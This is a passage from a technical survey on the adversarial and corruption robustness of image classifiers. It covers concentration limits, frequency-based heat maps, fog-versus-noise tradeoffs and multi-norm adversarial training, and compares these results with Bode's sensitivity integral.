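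Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most results for ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were close to the formula. For one ImageNet picture, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to target any class found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on noise errors for a single class can greatly overstate a picture's safety.

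The formula sets a strict limit for the noisy pictures themselves, whatever the shape of the boundary. If noise causes errors with probability μ, at least half of the noisy pictures are within σ|Φ⁻¹(μ)| of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit. To withstand larger attacks on noisy pictures, such networks must make fewer errors in noise. Raising the limit from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level would require an error rate below about 3 in 10 million.

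Robustness to noise and robustness to small worst-case changes should therefore improve together, the opposite of a waterbed effect, and they largely did. Adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy inputs, and training on noise made them moderately more robust to attacks. Several published defences that only masked their gradients brought no improvement on noisy inputs, so testing on such inputs can help expose these defences.

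The first of two kinds of exception was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks without doing better in noise. This is possible because the strict limit applies to noisy pictures, and the decision boundary near the original pictures need not be flat. The second was fog and reduced contrast, which the inequality does not cover because they are not random noise. At the strongest contrast change, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Training on noise alone also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% with changed contrast.

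### How far networks are from the limit on real pictures

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, but researchers can estimate the limit from samples. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of handwritten digits that a classifier could get wrong while its errors stayed far from the other digits. They used a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robustness without a lower error rate.

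Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a more general method. It searches for a set that contains a given share of the pictures but has as few other pictures as possible within the attack radius. For ℓ∞ attacks, the algorithm finds dense clusters of training pictures, draws a box around each cluster, and treats everything outside the boxes as errors. It then counts how many test pictures are errors, and how many are errors or within reach of one. The table compares these sets with trained networks, including the leading ones from RobustBench:

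| Dataset and attack radius | Estimated set: errors before and after attack | Trained network: errors before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.4%, 8.3% | 1.2%, 10.7% (Mądry and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.2%, 29.2% | 12.7%, 53.0% (Mądry and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 5.9%, 18.1% | 6.4%, 24.7% (MeanSparse, 2024) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 about 0.5 | 5.1%, 5.8% | 4.5%, 12.7% (MeanSparse, 2024) |

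In 2018, the network was already near the estimated limit on handwritten digits but far from it on CIFAR-10, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason networks are fragile. Newer networks have closed much of the gap for ℓ∞ attacks, but under ℓ2 attacks the leading network's error rate is still more than twice the estimate.

The true limit may be even further away, because a better search could find a set with fewer pictures in reach. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches among half-spaces for such a set. But these sets are only patterns of errors, and nobody has shown how to train a classifier that makes its errors there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to sets whose pictures have sufficiently uncertain labels, which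 partly accounts for where errors are plausible.

### Networks that rely on few directions

If the geometry of the data allows more robustness, something else must keep networks from reaching it. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that networks base their decisions on too small a part of the input. The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019).

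Their first example has d training points, each with d random normal features and a class of its own. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point withstands any change shorter than half that distance, or about 39 for d = 3,072. A linear network can instead give each class a score that is exactly 1 on that class's point and 0 on all the others. Because each score is 0 on the other d − 1 points, it can depend only on the one direction perpendicular to all of them. A training point has length about √d, but its component in that direction is only about 1. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer with a perturbation whose size does not grow with d, so the network has only about 1/√d of the best possible robustness.

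For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues give a looser argument. Let θ be the angle between the direction in which a network's scores change fastest and the direction to the nearest picture of another class. If the scores are about equally steep everywhere, an attacker needs to move only about cos θ times as far as along the direct path. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so cos θ is close to 0.

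The experiments support the link with the angle better than they support the factor 1/√d. For 18 small linear networks with 12 inputs, the theory predicted that the ratio of a network's robustness to the best possible would average 0.33, and the measured average was 0.36. For four ImageNet pictures of English springers, the smallest successful change the researchers found was 6% to 8% of half the distance to the closest picture of an Afghan hound. At the network's usual input size of 299 × 299 pixels, 1/√d is only 0.2%. Half the distance to the closest picture is also a doubtful measure of the best possible robustness, because Yang and colleagues' measurements showed that the nearest photograph is a poor guide to a picture's class. None of these networks had adversarial training, and Gao and colleagues conclude only that the ratio "sometimes" falls to 1/√d.

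Gao and colleagues' explanation also conflicts with the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier becomes robust by ignoring weak features. Gao and colleagues argue that a weak feature may be a fragment of a strong one, in which case a robust classifier should use the whole feature rather than discard the fragment. If they are right, some networks could become more robust without giving up useful information.

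### Why a network inside a limit can improve everywhere

The limits in this section are inequalities, so a network far from them can reduce its errors on clean, noisy and adversarial inputs at the same time. By contrast, Bode's integral has a fixed value under its assumptions, so reducing sensitivity at some frequencies must increase it at others.

Under the concentration limits proved by Gilmer and colleagues and by Dohmatob, the maximum possible robustness rises as clean error falls, which is the opposite of the relationship in the Tsipras bound. A network already at one of these concentration limits could become more robust only by also becoming more accurate, so the limits cannot explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

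Geometry can still make robustness to one attack conflict with robustness to another. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved a tradeoff between robustness under different norms for data that lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

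## Robustness to high and low image frequencies, since 2019

Bode's integral adds up a feedback loop's sensitivity across frequencies, and researchers can similarly measure a neural network's robustness at different image frequencies. In 2019, Yin and colleagues found that training a network to resist noise makes it more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones, which looks more like a waterbed effect than any other result on neural networks.

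### How a Fourier heat map works

Any picture is a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times its pattern repeats across the picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, this frequency ranges from 0 (uniform brightness) to 16 (every second pixel light). Low frequencies carry large shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies.

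To build a heat map, Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test picture:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here U is a wave with ℓ2 norm 1 whose frequency and direction depend on i and j, v sets its strength, and r is randomly 1 or −1. For every wave, they recorded the share of altered pictures that the network got wrong. The heat map shows each wave's error rate as a coloured square, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. For CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 in each colour channel, which changes a typical colour value by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is four times the usual ℓ∞ attack radius, but the wave is not optimised to fool the network.

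The ordinary network made many errors at all frequencies except the lowest. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. On noise made up of only the nine lowest-frequency components, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two networks.

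### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues then tested whether the same pattern holds for more realistic damage. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five strengths:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
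| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

To explain the pattern, the researchers subtracted each original picture from its corrupted version and measured how much of the difference was at high frequencies. Random noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency energy than natural pictures. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training tended to help more against corruptions with more high-frequency energy.

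The evidence for a loss at low frequencies is strong for fog but mixed for contrast. The adversarially trained network lost 10 points when contrast fell, compared with 14 for the ordinary network, so its lower score in the table comes from its lower clean accuracy. But Ford and colleagues found a large extra loss at the strongest contrast change, and Gaussian augmentation clearly made networks perform worse on images with reduced contrast.

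Removing high frequencies from the input images raised accuracy on blur and noise but lowered it on fog and contrast corruptions. On ImageNet, mildly filtering out low frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. But on CIFAR-10, filtering out low frequencies lowered accuracy on all 15 corruptions, so a loss of accuracy on some corruptions does not always come with a gain on others.

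### Training on noise that resembles fog

If frequency explained everything, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network from fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The resulting network was more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in real fog fell:

| Thickness of fog | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
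|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinnest) | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 (thickest) | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Their explanation is that natural pictures hold most of their information at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss, but ignoring low ones discards much of the useful information. In their ImageNet tests, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones.

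The spectrum also leaves out how a corruption relates to the picture. Reducing contrast weakens the waves already in a picture, whereas random noise adds unrelated ones. Two corruptions can require different defences even if they have the same average spectrum, so a heat map alone cannot predict how well a network will perform in real fog.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained networks on images with randomly altered contrast, a low-frequency change. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness changes without falling on clean images. It also improved on some kinds of noise but fell on blur.

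### Combining networks and training methods

AutoAugment, the varied mixture of image transformations in the first table, improved accuracy on fog, contrast, noise and most kinds of blur at once. Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast transformations from the mixture, so the gain on contrast did not come from training on the corruption being tested. Accuracy fell on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation. The heat map still showed that the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies, and the researchers advised others to look for new weaknesses of this kind.

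Saikia and colleagues combined two specialised networks by averaging their predictions. They trained one on altered contrast, to handle low-frequency damage. They trained the other on noise and blur, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring values in its first layer, which discourages it from reacting to fine grain. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the results were:

| Model | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures |
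|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency specialist | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| High-frequency specialist | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Both specialists, averaged | 11.7% | 25.9% |
| Two general networks, averaged | 11.0% | 29.0% |

The pair of specialists did better on corrupted pictures than either alone, without making more errors on clean ones. Part of this gain comes from averaging two networks. The last row is the fairest comparison, because both general networks also trained on noise, blur and altered contrast. Specialising reduced the corruption error by a further 3.1 points but raised the clean error by 0.7 points.

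On the full ImageNet dataset, the pair had a clean error of 22.7%, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary network. Its corruption score was 47.9, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network, on a scale where lower is better and AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. So at least a system with two networks can be robust to both kinds of damage and also more accurate on clean images.

Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, tried to make a single network robust to attacks and to both low-frequency and high-frequency changes. They added a layer based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of a picture. The layer splits the network's internal values into one low-frequency part and three high-frequency parts, then averages the four. They reported robustness to both kinds of frequency change.

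The evidence for this is weak. It consists of a heat map with no accompanying numbers, and in a direct test on a wide network, adding the layer raised robust accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.6 points, depending on the attack. The layer also does less than its description suggests. With the Haar wavelet that Yan and colleagues used, the four components of each 2 × 2 block add up to twice one of the block's original values. Averaging them therefore keeps one value in four and halves it, which does not favour any frequency.

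### Whether the total sensitivity is fixed

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity without adding waves one by one. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and took its Fourier transform, F, which gives the effect of slightly changing each wave. They then grouped the waves into rings of similar frequency. The sensitivity of ring k is its share of the total:

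$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{ring } k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{\text{all rings}} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

Ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle ones on ImageNet and low ones on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three. Sensitivity to each frequency was measured as a share of the network's total sensitivity. When one share rises, others must fall, but only because dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. A network could become half as sensitive at every frequency without changing any of its shares.

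Krishnamachari and colleagues also ran an experiment that does test for a fixed total. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes a network's sensitivity towards low, middle or all frequencies. Then they added single waves of size 4 to test pictures, as in a heat map, and averaged accuracy over all the waves:

| Sensitivity pushed towards | SVHN, clean | SVHN, average over waves | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, average over waves |
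|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target (ordinary training) | 96.4% | 77.4% | 94.9% | 31.5% |
| Low frequencies | 95.1% | 91.0% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Middle frequencies | 93.1% | 70.9% | 90.6% | 54.3% |
| All frequencies | 96.4% | 71.1% | 87.9% | 48.7% |

The average is not fixed. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 31.5% to 54.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points. Clean accuracy does not determine the average either, since two of the SVHN networks had the same clean accuracy but averages 6 points apart.

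Bode's integral adds up logarithms rather than error rates, so these figures do not rule out every possible total. No total of sensitivity across frequencies can be the same for all networks, because a classifier that always answers "cat" is insensitive at every frequency. A total based on the logarithm of the scores' gradient varies even among accurate networks, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles that gradient at every frequency without changing any answers.

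A network can also become more robust to both kinds of damage at once. On 25 classes of ImageNet, a penalty that pushed the network's sensitivity towards all frequencies raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 88.5%. It also raised accuracy on all 12 corruptions that Krishnamachari and colleagues listed, including fog (from 44.6% to 59.7%) and defocus blur (from 59.2% to 65.8%). The list did not include noise, and doubling the penalty's weight reduced accuracy in fog to 40.5%. The adversarially trained network reached 13.7% in fog, although its clean accuracy was only 3 points below the ordinary network's.

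### Recent vision and vision-language models

The shift towards low frequencies also occurs in newer models. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that adversarial training moved the early filters of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, towards low frequencies. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that begins with low-frequency versions of pictures and introduces high frequencies later. The resulting models were more robust to fog, frost and changes in contrast and brightness, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions.

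Other experiments found smaller or less regular tradeoffs. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a method that favours low frequencies raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 70.8% to 68.8%. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that a standard penalty on large weights, which also favours low frequencies, made a network better on low-resolution images but worse on Gaussian noise, whereas Yin and colleagues' networks with a low-frequency bias had done better on such noise. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained a network using data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The network resisted high-frequency noise better than an ordinary one but did worse on heavily pixelated images.

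The results also depend on the data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks in which the class depends mainly on texture. Even light fog reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, because the networks had relied on unnecessary low-frequency cues. Removing low-frequency components improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Ignoring low frequencies can therefore be a good strategy for such tasks, although Yin and colleagues found it harmful for ordinary photographs.

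Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a method from the study of human vision, showing models faint patterns at different frequencies and asking whether a pattern was present. A model's sensitivity at each frequency is 1 divided by the contrast at which it answers "yes" half the time. The eight models' sensitivity curves differed in both overall height and shape. The researchers then added equally strong noise at each frequency to photographs. For the two models whose results they present, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model was most sensitive.

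The wording of a question can change a model's robustness. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) asked two sizes of Qwen3-VL about pictures with 78 kinds and strengths of damage. Adding polite filler to the questions spread the model's attention over more frequencies in most tests. For the larger model, it also reduced the variance of the damage's effect on the correct answer's log probability by 70% to 81%. Part of this reduction may reflect higher confidence, since the log probability was already close to its maximum. But accuracy rose too. On one set of questions about photographs, it went from 83.9% to 84.9% for undamaged pictures and from 81.6% to 82.9% for damaged ones.

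Bucarelli and colleagues also found that high-frequency damage changed the model's answers least in three of four tests. They did not make the different kinds of damage equally strong, so this does not establish that the model is less sensitive to high frequencies. Their attention measure consists of shares that add up to 1 by definition, so it cannot be evidence of a conserved total.

### Why image frequency is not loop frequency

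None of these studies found a fixed total, and Bode's proof gives no reason to expect one. In a feedback loop, frequency means cycles per second. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), the hand's response peaks at 1 to 2 cycles per second, the rate at which the stick swings. A loop amplifies disturbances at some frequencies because its corrections arrive late. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the integral to the difference in the loop's speed with and without feedback.

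Spatial frequency is the number of cycles across a picture. A classifier receives all the pixels at once, so it can use those on every side of a point, and it has no delayed correction that could amplify a disturbance. Even a simple image filter can halve the strength of every wave in a picture without amplifying any. Under Bode's theorem, a feedback loop whose integral must be zero cannot have a sensitivity of ½ at every frequency.

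Because a classifier is nonlinear, its heat map also depends on the pictures and on the strength of the added wave, and two waves together can cause an error that neither causes alone.

Robustness at different frequencies could still conflict, because a network can resist damage at some frequencies by ignoring them, but it has to use others to classify images at all. Photographs contain useful information at both low and high frequencies, which leaves some choice about which to use. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks that were over 30% accurate on images reduced to blobs of colour, and others that reached 50% using high-frequency detail that people can barely see. A network that uses both low and high frequencies can rely on one when the other is damaged, which would explain why varied training improves accuracy on fog and noise together.

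Some networks did well on both fog and noise, so when networks trained only on random noise lose accuracy in fog, the loss looks like a side effect of the training method. This is less clear for adversarial training, because the networks that did well on both were not trained against attacks.

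## Robustness to one perturbation type and its effect on others, since 2018

An attacker can choose a perturbation that the defender did not train for, whereas fog and noise occur by accident. Since 2018, researchers have measured how adversarial training on one threat model, such as an ℓ∞ ball, affects robustness to perturbations outside it.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, wrote that adversarial training "tends to exacerbate other vulnerabilities". Their clearest test used a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images with pixel values from 0 to 1. One attack changed every pixel by up to 0.25. The other attack set a few pixels to 1 and left the rest unchanged.

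A classifier trained in the ordinary way resisted an attack that changed a few pixels, but had only 1% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel. A second classifier, adversarially trained against the every-pixel attack, was 71% accurate under that attack and about 96% accurate on unaltered images, but setting about 20 pixels to 1 left it no better than chance. A third classifier, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), was reasonably robust to both attacks, though it was only 41% accurate when every pixel could change.

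The comparison probably overstates the ordinary classifier's robustness. Galloway and colleagues chose the pixels using the largest and smallest weights of classifiers tuned to resist ℓ∞ changes, so the few-pixel attack was not designed for the ordinary one.

Their results on CIFAR-10 do not show the same harm. When they randomly swapped 26% of the values in each picture, adversarial training roughly doubled accuracy, from 15.4% for an ordinary network to 31.7% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A far smaller network, trained with both weight decay and adversarial training, reached 63.1%.

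### Why one norm can conflict with another

The result for 3s and 7s has a simple explanation. A linear classifier's answer is the sign of its score, a weighted sum of the features. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 attacker has a total of ε to spend and does best by spending it all on the feature with the largest weight. The score then falls by only ε times that one weight. In general, for weights w, a change δ and norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

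$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \left(-w\cdot\delta\right) = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q$$

The norm on the right is called the dual of the norm on the left. The margin, the size of the smallest change that can flip the answer, is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights.

Suppose there are two features, and the two classes sit at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). These are the margins for three choices of weights:

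| Weights | Score at (2, 1) | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each row is the best linear classifier for one norm. Spreading the weight evenly gives the largest ℓ1 margin, because no single feature matters much, but it gives an ℓ∞ attacker two features to exploit. Putting all the weight on the stronger feature leaves an ℓ∞ attacker only one, but reduces the ℓ1 margin. Training against ℓ∞ changes effectively penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to leave a few large weights and many near zero. An attacker who can change only a few pixels can then target those with large weights.

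Whether this conflict matters depends on the attacker's radii. If the radius is 1 in both norms, all three classifiers are safe. If it is 1.8 in ℓ∞ and 2.3 in ℓ1, no linear classifier is safe against both attacks, because an ℓ∞ margin of 1.8 requires the second weight to be at most a quarter of the first, and the ℓ1 margin is then at most 2.25. A classifier with a curved boundary can still resist both, because the points an attacker can reach from one class do not overlap with those reachable from the other. Some of the conflict therefore comes from using linear classifiers.

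### Perturbations that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether the conflict can remain when the classifier's form is unrestricted. They called two perturbation types mutually exclusive if every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this means no classifier beats random guessing on average. The definition makes less sense with more classes. With ten classes, the threshold is an error rate of 10%, whereas random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

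Tramèr and Boneh used the two-class dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature, x₁, and many weak features with mean η or −η. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η can reverse the weak features but not x₁. An ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 can flip x₁ between 1 and −1 but can hardly affect thousands of weak features. They proved that these two threat models are mutually exclusive.

Their proof compares two altered examples. Take a +1 example and shift its weak features, so that x₁ still favours +1 but the weak features favour −1. Now take a −1 example and flip x₁. Again x₁ favours +1 and the weak features favour −1. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier cannot tell them apart. If it answers +1 for a share s of them, it is right on a share s of the first kind and wrong on a share s of the second. The same holds with the signs reversed. Averaged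 over both labels,

$$\text{accuracy}_{\infty} + \text{accuracy}_{1} = 1$$

With the same numbers as before (x₁ right 95% of the time, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03), a classifier that follows only x₁ scores 95% when the weak features shift and 5% when x₁ flips. One that follows only the average of the weak features scores 0.1% and 99.9%, and one that always answers +1 scores 50% on both. For these two fixed changes on this dataset, the sum of the two accuracies is strictly conserved at 100%, because no design or training method can alter it.

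Under the full threat models, the two robust accuracies add up to at most 100%, because an attacker who may choose any change in the ball does at least as well as one who makes the fixed change. For instance, the classifier that uses only x₁ has 0% robust accuracy against ℓ1 attacks and 95% against the other type, because an ℓ1 attacker can change x₁ when it is right and leave it alone when it is already wrong.

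The limit also depends on the radii. If the ℓ1 radius is below 1, the attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, and a classifier that predicts this sign has 95% robust accuracy under both attacks, for a total of 190%.

Tramèr and Boneh worked out an intermediate case, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η, an ℓ1 radius of 3 and slightly different values for the features. A classifier with a curved boundary can then withstand both attacks on at least 65% of examples, while no linear classifier can do better than guessing. But an attacker who combines the two can use two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to centre every weak feature on zero and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₁ to zero. Nothing in the altered example then depends on the label, so every classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

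### Noise against rotations and shifts

A second theorem compares ℓ∞ changes with small rotations and shifts of an image. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and let the strong feature vary a little around the label's value, +1 or −1. The weak features are interchangeable, so rearranging them has no effect, and a rotation or shift can only move the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

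A classifier can resist such shifts by ignoring all N positions and relying on the remaining weak features, but an ℓ∞ attacker can override those. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails when a shift hides that feature among the weak ones. For any classifier, the average error under the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

The hard part of the proof is showing that moving features can make the strong feature seem to have flipped sign. If the attacker swaps the strong feature into a random position, it is hard to notice among N random values, so the result looks almost the same whether the strong feature favours +1 or −1. The attacker can then look for a weak feature that happens to resemble a strong one with the wrong sign, and move it into the strong feature's place. The rest of the argument is the same as for ℓ1, apart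 from a small error because the resemblance is imperfect.

Tramèr and Boneh calculated that, with at least 200 weak features and 49 positions, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under the ℓ∞ attack and another can do so under shifts. However, any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two attacks. They cautioned that these distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorems do not establish that the same conflict exists for photographs.

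### Measurements on digits and photographs

To look for the conflict in real networks, Tramèr and Boneh trained a separate network against each attack and tested it on the others. For MNIST the radii were 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. For CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2,000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1. Each figure for an attack is the accuracy on 1,000 pictures under the strongest combination of attacks they tried:

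| Dataset and training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| MNIST, against ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| MNIST, against ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| MNIST, against ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | not tested |
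| CIFAR-10, against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |

Whether these figures show a loss depends on which networks are compared. Under the ℓ1 attack, the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ was 66 points less accurate than the one trained against ℓ1, but no less accurate than the ordinary network, within sampling error. On CIFAR-10, training against either norm raised accuracy under both. Training against ℓ∞ also raised accuracy there under rotations and shifts, from 5.9% to about 9%, though a network trained against rotations and shifts reached about 83%.

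Training against one perturbation type has a waterbed effect only if it makes a network less robust to another type than it would have been without that training. If the network is only less robust to the other type than a network trained against that type, this shows just that robustness did not fully carry over. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) relies on the second comparison when it reports that improving ℓ∞ robustness typically compromises ℓ2 robustness. In its CIFAR-10 results, a mid-sized network trained against ℓ∞ had robust accuracies of 44.4% in ℓ∞ and 57.0% in ℓ2. A network of the same design trained on both norms did better on both, at 46.2% and 65.1%. The table does not include a network trained without adversarial perturbations, so it cannot show whether ℓ∞ training lowered ℓ2 robustness.

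Another drawback of using the ordinary networks in Tramèr and Boneh's tests as a baseline is that most of their robust accuracies were at or near zero, so they could hardly fall further. If training against ℓ∞ perturbations made a CIFAR-10 network more fragile in some other respect, a test at these radii might miss it. A fairer test would also use smaller perturbations, at which an ordinary network still classifies many images correctly.

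### How gradient masking hides a failure to transfer

On MNIST, gradient-based attacks alone would have wrongly suggested that ℓ∞ training also protects against ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. The ℓ∞-trained network was 78.1% accurate under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, compared with 74.7% for the network trained against that attack. Its accuracy was 14.0% under a gradient-free ℓ2 attack. Under ℓ1 attacks, its accuracy was 66.9% with gradients and 15.0% without.

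Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black (value 0), so an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 cannot raise them far enough to have much effect. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers can raise a few pixels well past the threshold. But the gradient through these units is zero below 0.3, so it does not indicate which pixels to raise. An attack that tries changes and checks the network's output, without using gradients, can find them.

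In the same paper, Tramèr and Boneh introduced training against all three norms at once, which on MNIST only partly closed the gap to networks trained against a single norm. The jointly trained networks had the same thresholds. Adversarial training with strong gradient attacks can therefore produce gradient masking by itself, so gradient-free attacks are essential when testing transfer between norms.

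### Radii in different norms are not equivalent

The ℓ2-trained network's 0.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack also depends on the choice of radii. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, more than four times the radius of 2 used in training. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.07, every permitted change would be inside the ℓ2 ball, so robust accuracy in ℓ∞ could be no lower than in ℓ2, where the network scored 71.8%. The same network can therefore appear to have almost no ℓ∞ robustness or a good deal of it, depending on the radius, and no formula determines which ℓ∞ radius is equivalent to an ℓ2 radius of 2.

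Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested five types of attack on full-resolution pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic and JPEG, each at six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks. An elastic attack shifts pixels along a smooth pattern, as if the picture were printed on rubber. A JPEG attack alters the picture in the coordinates that JPEG compression uses, with a bound on the largest change to any coordinate. Each attack was designed to make the network give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random.

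Kang and colleagues suggested two rules for choosing the range of sizes. Training against the smallest size should leave accuracy on unaltered pictures about as high as ordinary training does. The largest size should substantially reduce accuracy even after adversarial training, or alter pictures enough to confuse people. To show what happens when a study breaks these rules, they dropped the smaller ℓ1, elastic and JPEG changes and the larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. The remaining results falsely suggested that ℓ1 was a stronger attack than ℓ∞, ℓ2 or JPEG, and that training against the other types gave almost no protection from elastic changes. The full grid showed that such training does protect against weak elastic changes.

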